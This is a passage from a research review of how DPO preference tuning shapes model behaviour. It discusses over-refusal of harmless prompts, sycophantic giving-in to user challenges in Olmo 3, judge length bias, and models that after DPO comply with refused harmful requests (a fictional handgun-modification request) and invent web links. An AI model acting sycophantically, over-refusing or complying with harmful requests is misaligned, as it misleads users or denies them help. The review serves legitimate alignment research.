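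The figures for harmless prompts don't fit together either. Gemini had to class each reply as helpful, partly helpful or a refusal, with half credit for partial help. If a model refused 11% of prompts, the other 89% must have earned at least half credit each, so its helpfulness score should be at least 44.5%. The reported scores are 25.5% and 23.5%, so the two columns must come from different counts. We can't safely attribute the drop in false refusals or the poor wording to DPO.

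### Adding harmless cases

There is better evidence that DPO can teach a model to refuse selectively when its training data include both questions it should answer and questions it should refuse. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,918 questions about Australian law. Each question appeared twice. When the accompanying passage contained the answer, the correct answer was the chosen response and a fixed refusal sentence was the rejected one. When the passage came from an unrelated document, the labels were reversed. Neither the topic nor the opening words could predict the label, so the model had to compare the question with the passage.

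On new questions, refusals fell from 53.2% to 1.5% when the passage was right and rose from 87.3% to 99.3% when it was wrong. The test had 150 questions. Since 53.2% and 1.5% of 150 aren't whole numbers, Maniyar and colleagues may have calculated those two figures on a slightly different set, but the drop is far too large for this to matter.

What the model learned is less certain. Most of the original over-refusal came from the prompt's instruction to use the refusal sentence if the passage wasn't sufficient. Without that instruction, the untrained model almost always answered when it had the right passage. DPO therefore corrected a small model's misuse of an instruction, which may be easier than undoing over-refusal caused by training. The wrong passages came from unrelated documents chosen at random, so a model could reject many of them just by noticing that the names didn't match. A passage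 from the right case that lacked one essential fact would be a harder test. The model also became more selective about when to refuse, but it used the same sentence for every refusal.

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes a deployed assistant for financial advisers, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the developers used DPO to teach it limits that were hard to write as rules. Compliance officers created 2,038 preference pairs by comparing responses to sensitive queries. The first DPO run produced an over-refusal rate of 8%. The developers then added about 300 pairs in which a helpful response was preferred to an overcautious one and raised beta from 0.1 to 0.2, after which over-refusal fell to 1.5%.

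There was only about one extra pair for every seven original pairs. But Liu doesn't separate the effect of the extra pairs from that of the higher beta. A higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference model, so it could have reduced over-refusal by itself.

In one example from the same project, DPO improved the model's judgement. When an adviser asked whether a client had recently withdrawn large sums, the model without DPO reported a withdrawal, then speculated that the client was losing confidence in the market and suggested monitoring her emotional state. This response had passed an automatic check for prohibited content. After DPO, the model reported only the withdrawal. One example isn't much evidence, but it shows how labellers who know a particular setting can pass that knowledge to the model through their labels.

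### Where refusal templates come from

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests and used a language model to classify them. Three models gave no reason in most of their refusals. The share was 92% for GPT-4o, 77% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o used identical wording in 72% of its unexplained refusals.

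The newer models gave reasons more often, usually ethical ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. The style of refusals could still be uniform in other ways, since 90% of refusals across all the models were explicit and hardly any included a softening phrase.

This survey compares finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced the templates. Meta used both SFT and DPO for Llama 3.1, while OpenAI hasn't published a full account of how it trained GPT-4o. The two Llama models refused in very similar styles despite their difference in size, which suggests that the style comes from their shared data or training.

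SFT alone is enough to produce stock refusals, because a model that imitates a dataset full of identical refusals will learn to repeat them. DPO can make the repetition worse. Suppose a model uses a stock refusal half the time and a tailored one otherwise, and labellers prefer the stock version in 55% of comparisons, perhaps because it never contains a mistake. Fitting that preference exactly at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the stock refusal by 7.4 and raises its share from 50% to 88%. None of the studies here tested how often this happens.

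The source of the refusals also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues at the video company Bilibili compared two kinds of chosen response for harmful requests while building a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). They used either refusals from a human-written collection or whatever the SFT model wrote when instructed to refuse. The human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities, while the model's own refusals avoided both problems. The report gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

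Li, Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The model assigned much lower probability to the human-written refusals than to its own. When a training step raises a token's probability, it pushes up the token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. That factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.1 for one at 90%, so training on unfamiliar refusals makes larger changes to the weights that all responses share. This doesn't always lead to more refusals, since the Manacá model still refused nothing after DPO.

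The report's example suggests another explanation. In reply to a request for a computer virus, the human-written refusal said only that it couldn't answer for now and invited a different question, which would fit almost any prompt. The model's refusal explained the damage viruses do and suggested ways to protect a computer. The better results could come from the familiar wording, from the closer fit to the request, or from both. Rewriting the stock refusals in the model's style, without adding any explanation, would help separate the two effects.

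### Judgement in conversation

Most of these studies measure only proxies for situational judgement. XSTest measures whether alarming words mislead a model, the legal test measures whether a model can recognise an irrelevant passage, and the Hausa quality ratings mostly reflect how well a model knows the language. A model could do well on all of them and still misread a worried parent or a person in distress.

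The survey of refusals is somewhat more relevant to situational judgement because it compares how models respond to different kinds of harm. Li, Wang and colleagues found that refusals were most sympathetic when a request concerned suicide or self-harm. About 40% of those refusals also condemned the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. The survey did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the condemnation could have come from any stage of training.

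*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how DPO affects judgement. It studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for clients who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. When the client argues against changing, a good counsellor acknowledges the client's view while still working towards the goal. Counsellors can fail by confronting the client, with warnings or lectures for instance, or by giving in and dropping the goal.

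Chen and colleagues took 298 such moments from counselling transcripts for training. The chosen responses were good in both respects, and the rejected ones were confrontational, capitulating or a mixture. A judge model then compared the trained and original models' replies to 142 new moments on different topics, deciding separately which reply kept better to the goal and which respected the client more. The table gives the win rates for the trained Qwen3-8B, where 50% means no change.

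| Method | Keeps to the goal | Respects the client |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on good responses | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against both failures | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

Penalising confrontation made the models more respectful but less persistent. Persistence fell by a similar amount in both, to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B and 38% in Llama-3.1-8B, and was below 50% in all nine training runs. The gain in respect was less reliable, at 51% for Qwen and 55% for Llama.

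One exchange shows how the model's judgement changed. A client said he didn't drink many beers in a row, just five or six over an evening. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The model trained against confrontation called his remark a good point and did not pursue the concern.

A rejected response can contain both something bad and something useful, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. For example, confrontational replies push too hard, but they also keep the conversation on the client's drinking. After training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "you should" and "have you considered" in 22.1% of its replies, down from 31.0%. The trade-off between respect and persistence grew when beta was 0.05 instead of 0.5, which gave the model more freedom to move away from the reference model. The win rate for persistence dropped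 to 26%, while the win rate for respect rose to 73%.

The drop in persistence isn't peculiar to preference tuning, because SFT on the good responses reduced it even more. Within DPO, however, the choice of rejected responses clearly mattered, since DPO against capitulation used chosen responses from the same pool and left persistence unchanged.

Chen and colleagues argue that the optimisation caused the loss of persistence, since an instruction in the prompt alone raised respect without significantly reducing persistence. The instruction certainly raised respect more than DPO did. But its estimated win rate for persistence has a margin of error from 37% to 53%, which overlaps with DPO's range of 35% to 45%, so it isn't clear that the instruction preserved persistence better.

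Three coders with training in counselling barely agreed on persistence. Their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.42 for respect. Their majority view matched the judge model's choice in 76% of the clear comparisons on persistence and 71% of those on respect. The loss of persistence was modest. The original Qwen3-8B scored 2.92 out of 3, and the trained versions stayed within the margin of error, so the change appeared only when the judge compared replies side by side.

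Balancing the rejected responses between capitulation and confrontation did little to remove the trade-off. The original models capitulated in only 3% to 8.5% of their sampled replies but confronted the client in 24% to 60%, so the examples of capitulation taught them little. When the researchers used only scripted bad replies, training accuracy reached about 80%, but the model's replies did not change. In the legal study, by contrast, the model made mistakes in both directions before training, and training on examples of both corrected them. This suggests that balanced pairs work best when they cover mistakes the model already makes.

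### Teaching reasons

Training a model on the reasons for a refusal could help it distinguish a dangerous purpose from a dangerous-sounding word. SFT experiments by Kumarage and colleagues give mixed results. Mistral-7B refused 8.2% of harmless requests after SFT with deliberated reasoning and 12.4% after SFT on safe responses alone. Qwen2.5-7B, which already had safety training, refused more with reasoning (6.4%) than without it (2.0%). The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When a single model wrote the reasoning without deliberation, the trained models were about as safe as those trained on deliberated reasoning but refused considerably more harmless requests.

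Hu's team applied the idea to DPO. They first fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning before answering, then examined the cases where the models still failed. In about 15% of these cases, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one text, so if the chosen response reaches a safe answer by faulty reasoning, DPO reinforces the faulty reasoning too.

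Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate DPO loss for each part. A judge model scores how harmful the reasoning and the answer are in both responses. If $d_r$ is the difference between the two responses' scores for reasoning and $d_a$ the difference for the answers, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

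If the reasoning scores differ by one point and the answer scores by four, the reasoning gets 20% of the weight and the answers get 80%. Training then concentrates on the part where the rejected response went wrong.

This makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't address over-refusal. The judge scores only harm, so reasoning that wrongly treats the cleaning question as dangerous would count as perfectly safe. To correct excess caution, the judge would also have to penalise such reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that SFT on reasoning about safety barely affected general ability in Llama-2-7B, with an average of 44.1% compared with 45.3% after ordinary SFT. General ability tests can miss over-refusal because few of their questions sound dangerous.

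Evidence from outside DPO suggests that teaching a model reasons can improve its behaviour in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases much like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. The experiments measured misbehaviour rather than excessive caution, so they don't show that this training would reduce over-refusal.

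### Partial help instead of refusal

Many requests have a useful answer somewhere between full compliance and refusal. A model can list cleaning products that shouldn't be mixed, and describe what to do after an accident, without explaining how to produce a toxic gas deliberately. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 39% of refusals included a substantive alternative, while 55% offered help with something else. They also cite studies in which users found short refusals more frustrating than replies that gave safe general information.

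Partial help can also make preference data less one-sided. The same request could appear in two pairs, one with partial help chosen over full compliance and the other with the same partial help chosen over a flat refusal. Refusals would then be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so their opening words would no longer identify the better response. The self-generated refusals in the Index data partly achieve this because they could include safe advice, but they were always the chosen response.

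Labelling such pairs is harder than deciding whether a model refused. The labeller has to judge how much information is safe, and the right amount for a pharmacist may be too much for a teenager. If the prompt doesn't identify the user, careful labellers may still disagree, and DPO will train the model towards their average view.

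## What unintended habits does preference data teach?

Developers write refusal pairs to change how a model refuses, but DPO also changes habits that nobody meant to change. It strengthens any feature that appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. A labeller may have rewarded the feature, or the model that wrote the chosen responses may have used it more.

Small differences can have large effects. Suppose 12% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones contain a web link, and links are unrelated to everything else in the responses. By the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for independently drawn responses, DPO multiplies the model's odds of including a link by

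$$\left(\frac{0.12/0.88}{0.10/0.90}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about 7.8 at a beta of 0.1. A model that used to include a link in 10% of its answers would then do so in 46%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented example. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so labellers who reward thoroughness also reward length, and some prefer a long answer even when it contains nothing extra. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in two datasets used in the original DPO experiments. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

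These gaps are small compared with the variation in response length, which has a standard deviation of about 74 tokens in the dialogues. Yet after DPO, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller betas made them even longer. The model that learned to prefer three headings to two overshot similarly, writing 81 headings.

The loss itself may add to the problem because it sums log-probabilities over every token. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO sensitive to length and reports that a modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

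Park and colleagues start further back, with the objective from which DPO derives. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat the derivation. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's initial weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Training therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter response won.

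The correction brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. At a given beta, it made no significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones. This comparison understates the correction's benefit, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and the corrected model's were shorter. Ordinary DPO models needed a higher beta to write answers of the same length, and the corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher than theirs on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries.

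Developers can also correct the data. Ettinger and colleagues observed that preference pipelines often promote verbose responses, so they capped the difference in length between the responses in each of Olmo 3's chat pairs. A cap removes the largest differences but can leave a small, consistent one. In Park's experiments, model responses doubled in length even though the average gap in the data was only three or four tokens.

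### When the judge has the same bias

A biased judge can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's are

$$\Delta q + b\,\Delta L$$

where $\Delta q$ is the change in quality, $\Delta L$ is the change in length in hundreds of tokens, and $b$ is the strength of the judge's length bias. Training makes the answers slightly worse, with $\Delta q = -0.3$, and 200 tokens longer. An unbiased judge would prefer the new answer 43% of the time. A judge with $b = 0.4$ would prefer it 62% of the time and report a clear improvement.

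If the training labels share the judge's bias, DPO will tend to increase whatever the judge overrates. More test questions won't fix this, and a different judge will help only if its biases are different.

Length-adjusted win rates, such as those of AlpacaEval 2, estimate what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long. In the example, this removes the second term and recovers the 43%. Park and colleagues found that the best open models of early 2024 matched strong closed models on ordinary win rates but lagged well behind after a length correction. They also cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates judged by GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since better models may include more useful detail, and a length correction can remove credit for that detail.

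The correction also deals only with length. A judge that favours bold text, a confident tone or agreement with the user will still overrate a model that has learned those habits. Tests with known answers avoid this problem and are especially useful for detecting sycophancy, which a judge might mistake for politeness.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues used a test of this kind. They picked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. None of the challenges suggested another answer. They measured the sycophantic agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

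For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. To find what caused the rise, the team repeated the DPO stage with different parts of the data. Training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate to 21.1%. Training on pairs in which the chosen response always came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised it to 38.1%, or 35% according to the paper's main text.

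The preference pairs didn't explicitly teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% came from multi-turn conversations. A search found just 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none of them were sycophantic. A judge model found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

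Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns the difference between its two teachers, even from text that doesn't display it. The larger Qwen3 model gives in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. For 15 pairs of teachers, the team compared the student's final rate with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and the rejected responses. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation between students. The table shows some of the results. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

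| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 rows support the explanation well. The smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when its responses were preferred. The last two rows contradict the explanation. The 14B Qwen3 model gives in slightly less often than the 4B model, yet preferring its responses doubled the student's rate, while preferring the 4B model's responses halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes.

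The three students trained to prefer the 0.6B model's responses ended with the lowest rates, all below 1%, but their accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to between 28% and 41%, partly because many of their answers contained no readable choice.

Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses raised the rate more than training on the chosen responses alone. SFT on the chosen responses raised it only to 21.3%, while six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, raised it to between 32% and 45%.

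### Can developers filter it out?

Removing the worst examples works when relatively few pairs cause the problem. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests more often after DPO when the prompt also contained a distractor, and they traced this habit to the preference data. Their method averages the model's internal activity over each response and subtracts the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. It then looks for pairs whose difference points in the same direction as the change DPO caused in the model. Removing the 30,000 closest matches reduced the behaviour by 63%.

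Blank and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy in Olmo 3, but removing even 60,000 pairs didn't reduce it. Training on a random sample of 10,000 strong-over-weak pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, while 50,000 raised it to 27.3% and about 75,000 matched the original DPO stage. These results suggest that nearly every pair carries a little of the signal, so plenty remains after some pairs are removed.

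The team therefore recommends choosing teacher models that are about equally sycophantic for the chosen and rejected responses. One way to do this could be to have a judge pick responses from a large pool of models. Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from such a pool, gave in 11.4% of the time before DPO and 7.0% after. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

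The team's results suggest this would help only partly. Two of the pairings that preferred a larger model were already closely matched. Preferring Qwen3 14B to 4B gave the student a rate of 24.5%, and preferring the 3B Llama 3.2 model (26.3%) to the 1B version (24.2%) gave it 21.9%. Both rates are well below the 38.1% from the original two teachers but well above the 12.5% before DPO. A pool with a judge also raised Olmo 3's rate. Developers would also need to check that they kept the ability gains that strong-over-weak pairs can bring.

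### How much sycophancy comes from earlier training?

DPO plays a smaller role by other measures. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each training stage on three benchmarks, which covered giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

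On the benchmark closest to Blank's test, Olmo 3 gave up correct answers 60.5% of the time after SFT, 63.8% after DPO and 67.9% after reinforcement learning. The two studies tested the same model, so the wording of the challenges and the choice of questions probably explain much of the difference. Yang's challenges escalate, adding justifications and citations to the user's claim. Blank's team also tried six challenges that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model gave in to these 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, but the SFT rate left little room for an increase. DPO seems to have made Olmo 3 give in to mild pressure it had previously resisted, whereas it already gave in to stronger pressure before DPO.

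Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In all three models, chosen responses activated it more than rejected ones. But SFT data activated it to a broadly similar degree, and Olmo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many examples in SFT as in DPO. SFT is therefore a likely source of much of the sycophancy, although the measurements are correlational. Other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so preferences may still have contributed indirectly.

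### Predicting habits before training

Most of these findings came from training a model and then testing it for a suspected fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of training from the preference pairs alone. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and used the preference data that the Allen Institute for AI published for Olmo 3.

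Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or bold text. The main version of the method has five steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the SFT model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together.
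3. Group pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response the label favours.
4. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often each group of features appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the data.
5. Keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the dataset, and rank them by size.

Longer responses activate more features of every kind. If chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, almost any concept will seem preferred without the subtraction in step 4.

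To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and then on its preference pairs, and compared the outputs before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from the preference dataset, so accuracy on unfamiliar prompts could be lower.

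### Tracing and fixing a safety problem

The most serious prediction was that the data would weaken refusals of harmful requests. In some pairs, the chosen response complied with such a request and the rejected one refused. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user tells the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world and find a drug dealer. After DPO, the model helped with a previously refused request about illegally modifying a handgun, presented as research for a thriller.

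The same decline appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on Tülu 3's preference data instead. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so part of the change was a general shift towards complying. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says that Goodfire traced part of the increase in harmful compliance to these pairs, so other causes may also have contributed.

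The most successful repair changed the reward during training. It works much like Park's length correction, but uses how strongly a response expresses a concept instead of how many tokens it contains. Developers can use it to cancel a preference in the data or, with the opposite sign, to strengthen a behaviour such as refusal. Removing suspect pairs can only stop a model from learning an unwanted habit.

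Of the methods Bhalla and colleagues tried, this one most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Goodfire describes the result as better safety with a performance gain similar to ordinary DPO's. The paper more cautiously reports that the repaired models kept much of DPO's gain in general accuracy. Developers can choose how strongly to apply the correction, but strengthening it to improve safety can reduce that gain further.

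Narrower habits were harder to remove. After DPO, the model supplied more web links when users asked for help with sensitive problems, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented. It also praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics and readily wrote fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish. The best repairs reduced these habits on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs didn't fully remove that habit, perhaps because the SFT data contained many more examples of it.

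Bhalla and colleagues found little clear sycophancy in the preference data beyond the physics examples, and DPO barely changed their model's scores on general sycophancy benchmarks. But Blank's team trained Tülu 3 8B, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data, and the model gave in to plain challenges 28.6% of the time, up from 11.4% after SFT. Because the preference pairs contained almost no sycophantic text, searching for it would not have predicted that rise.
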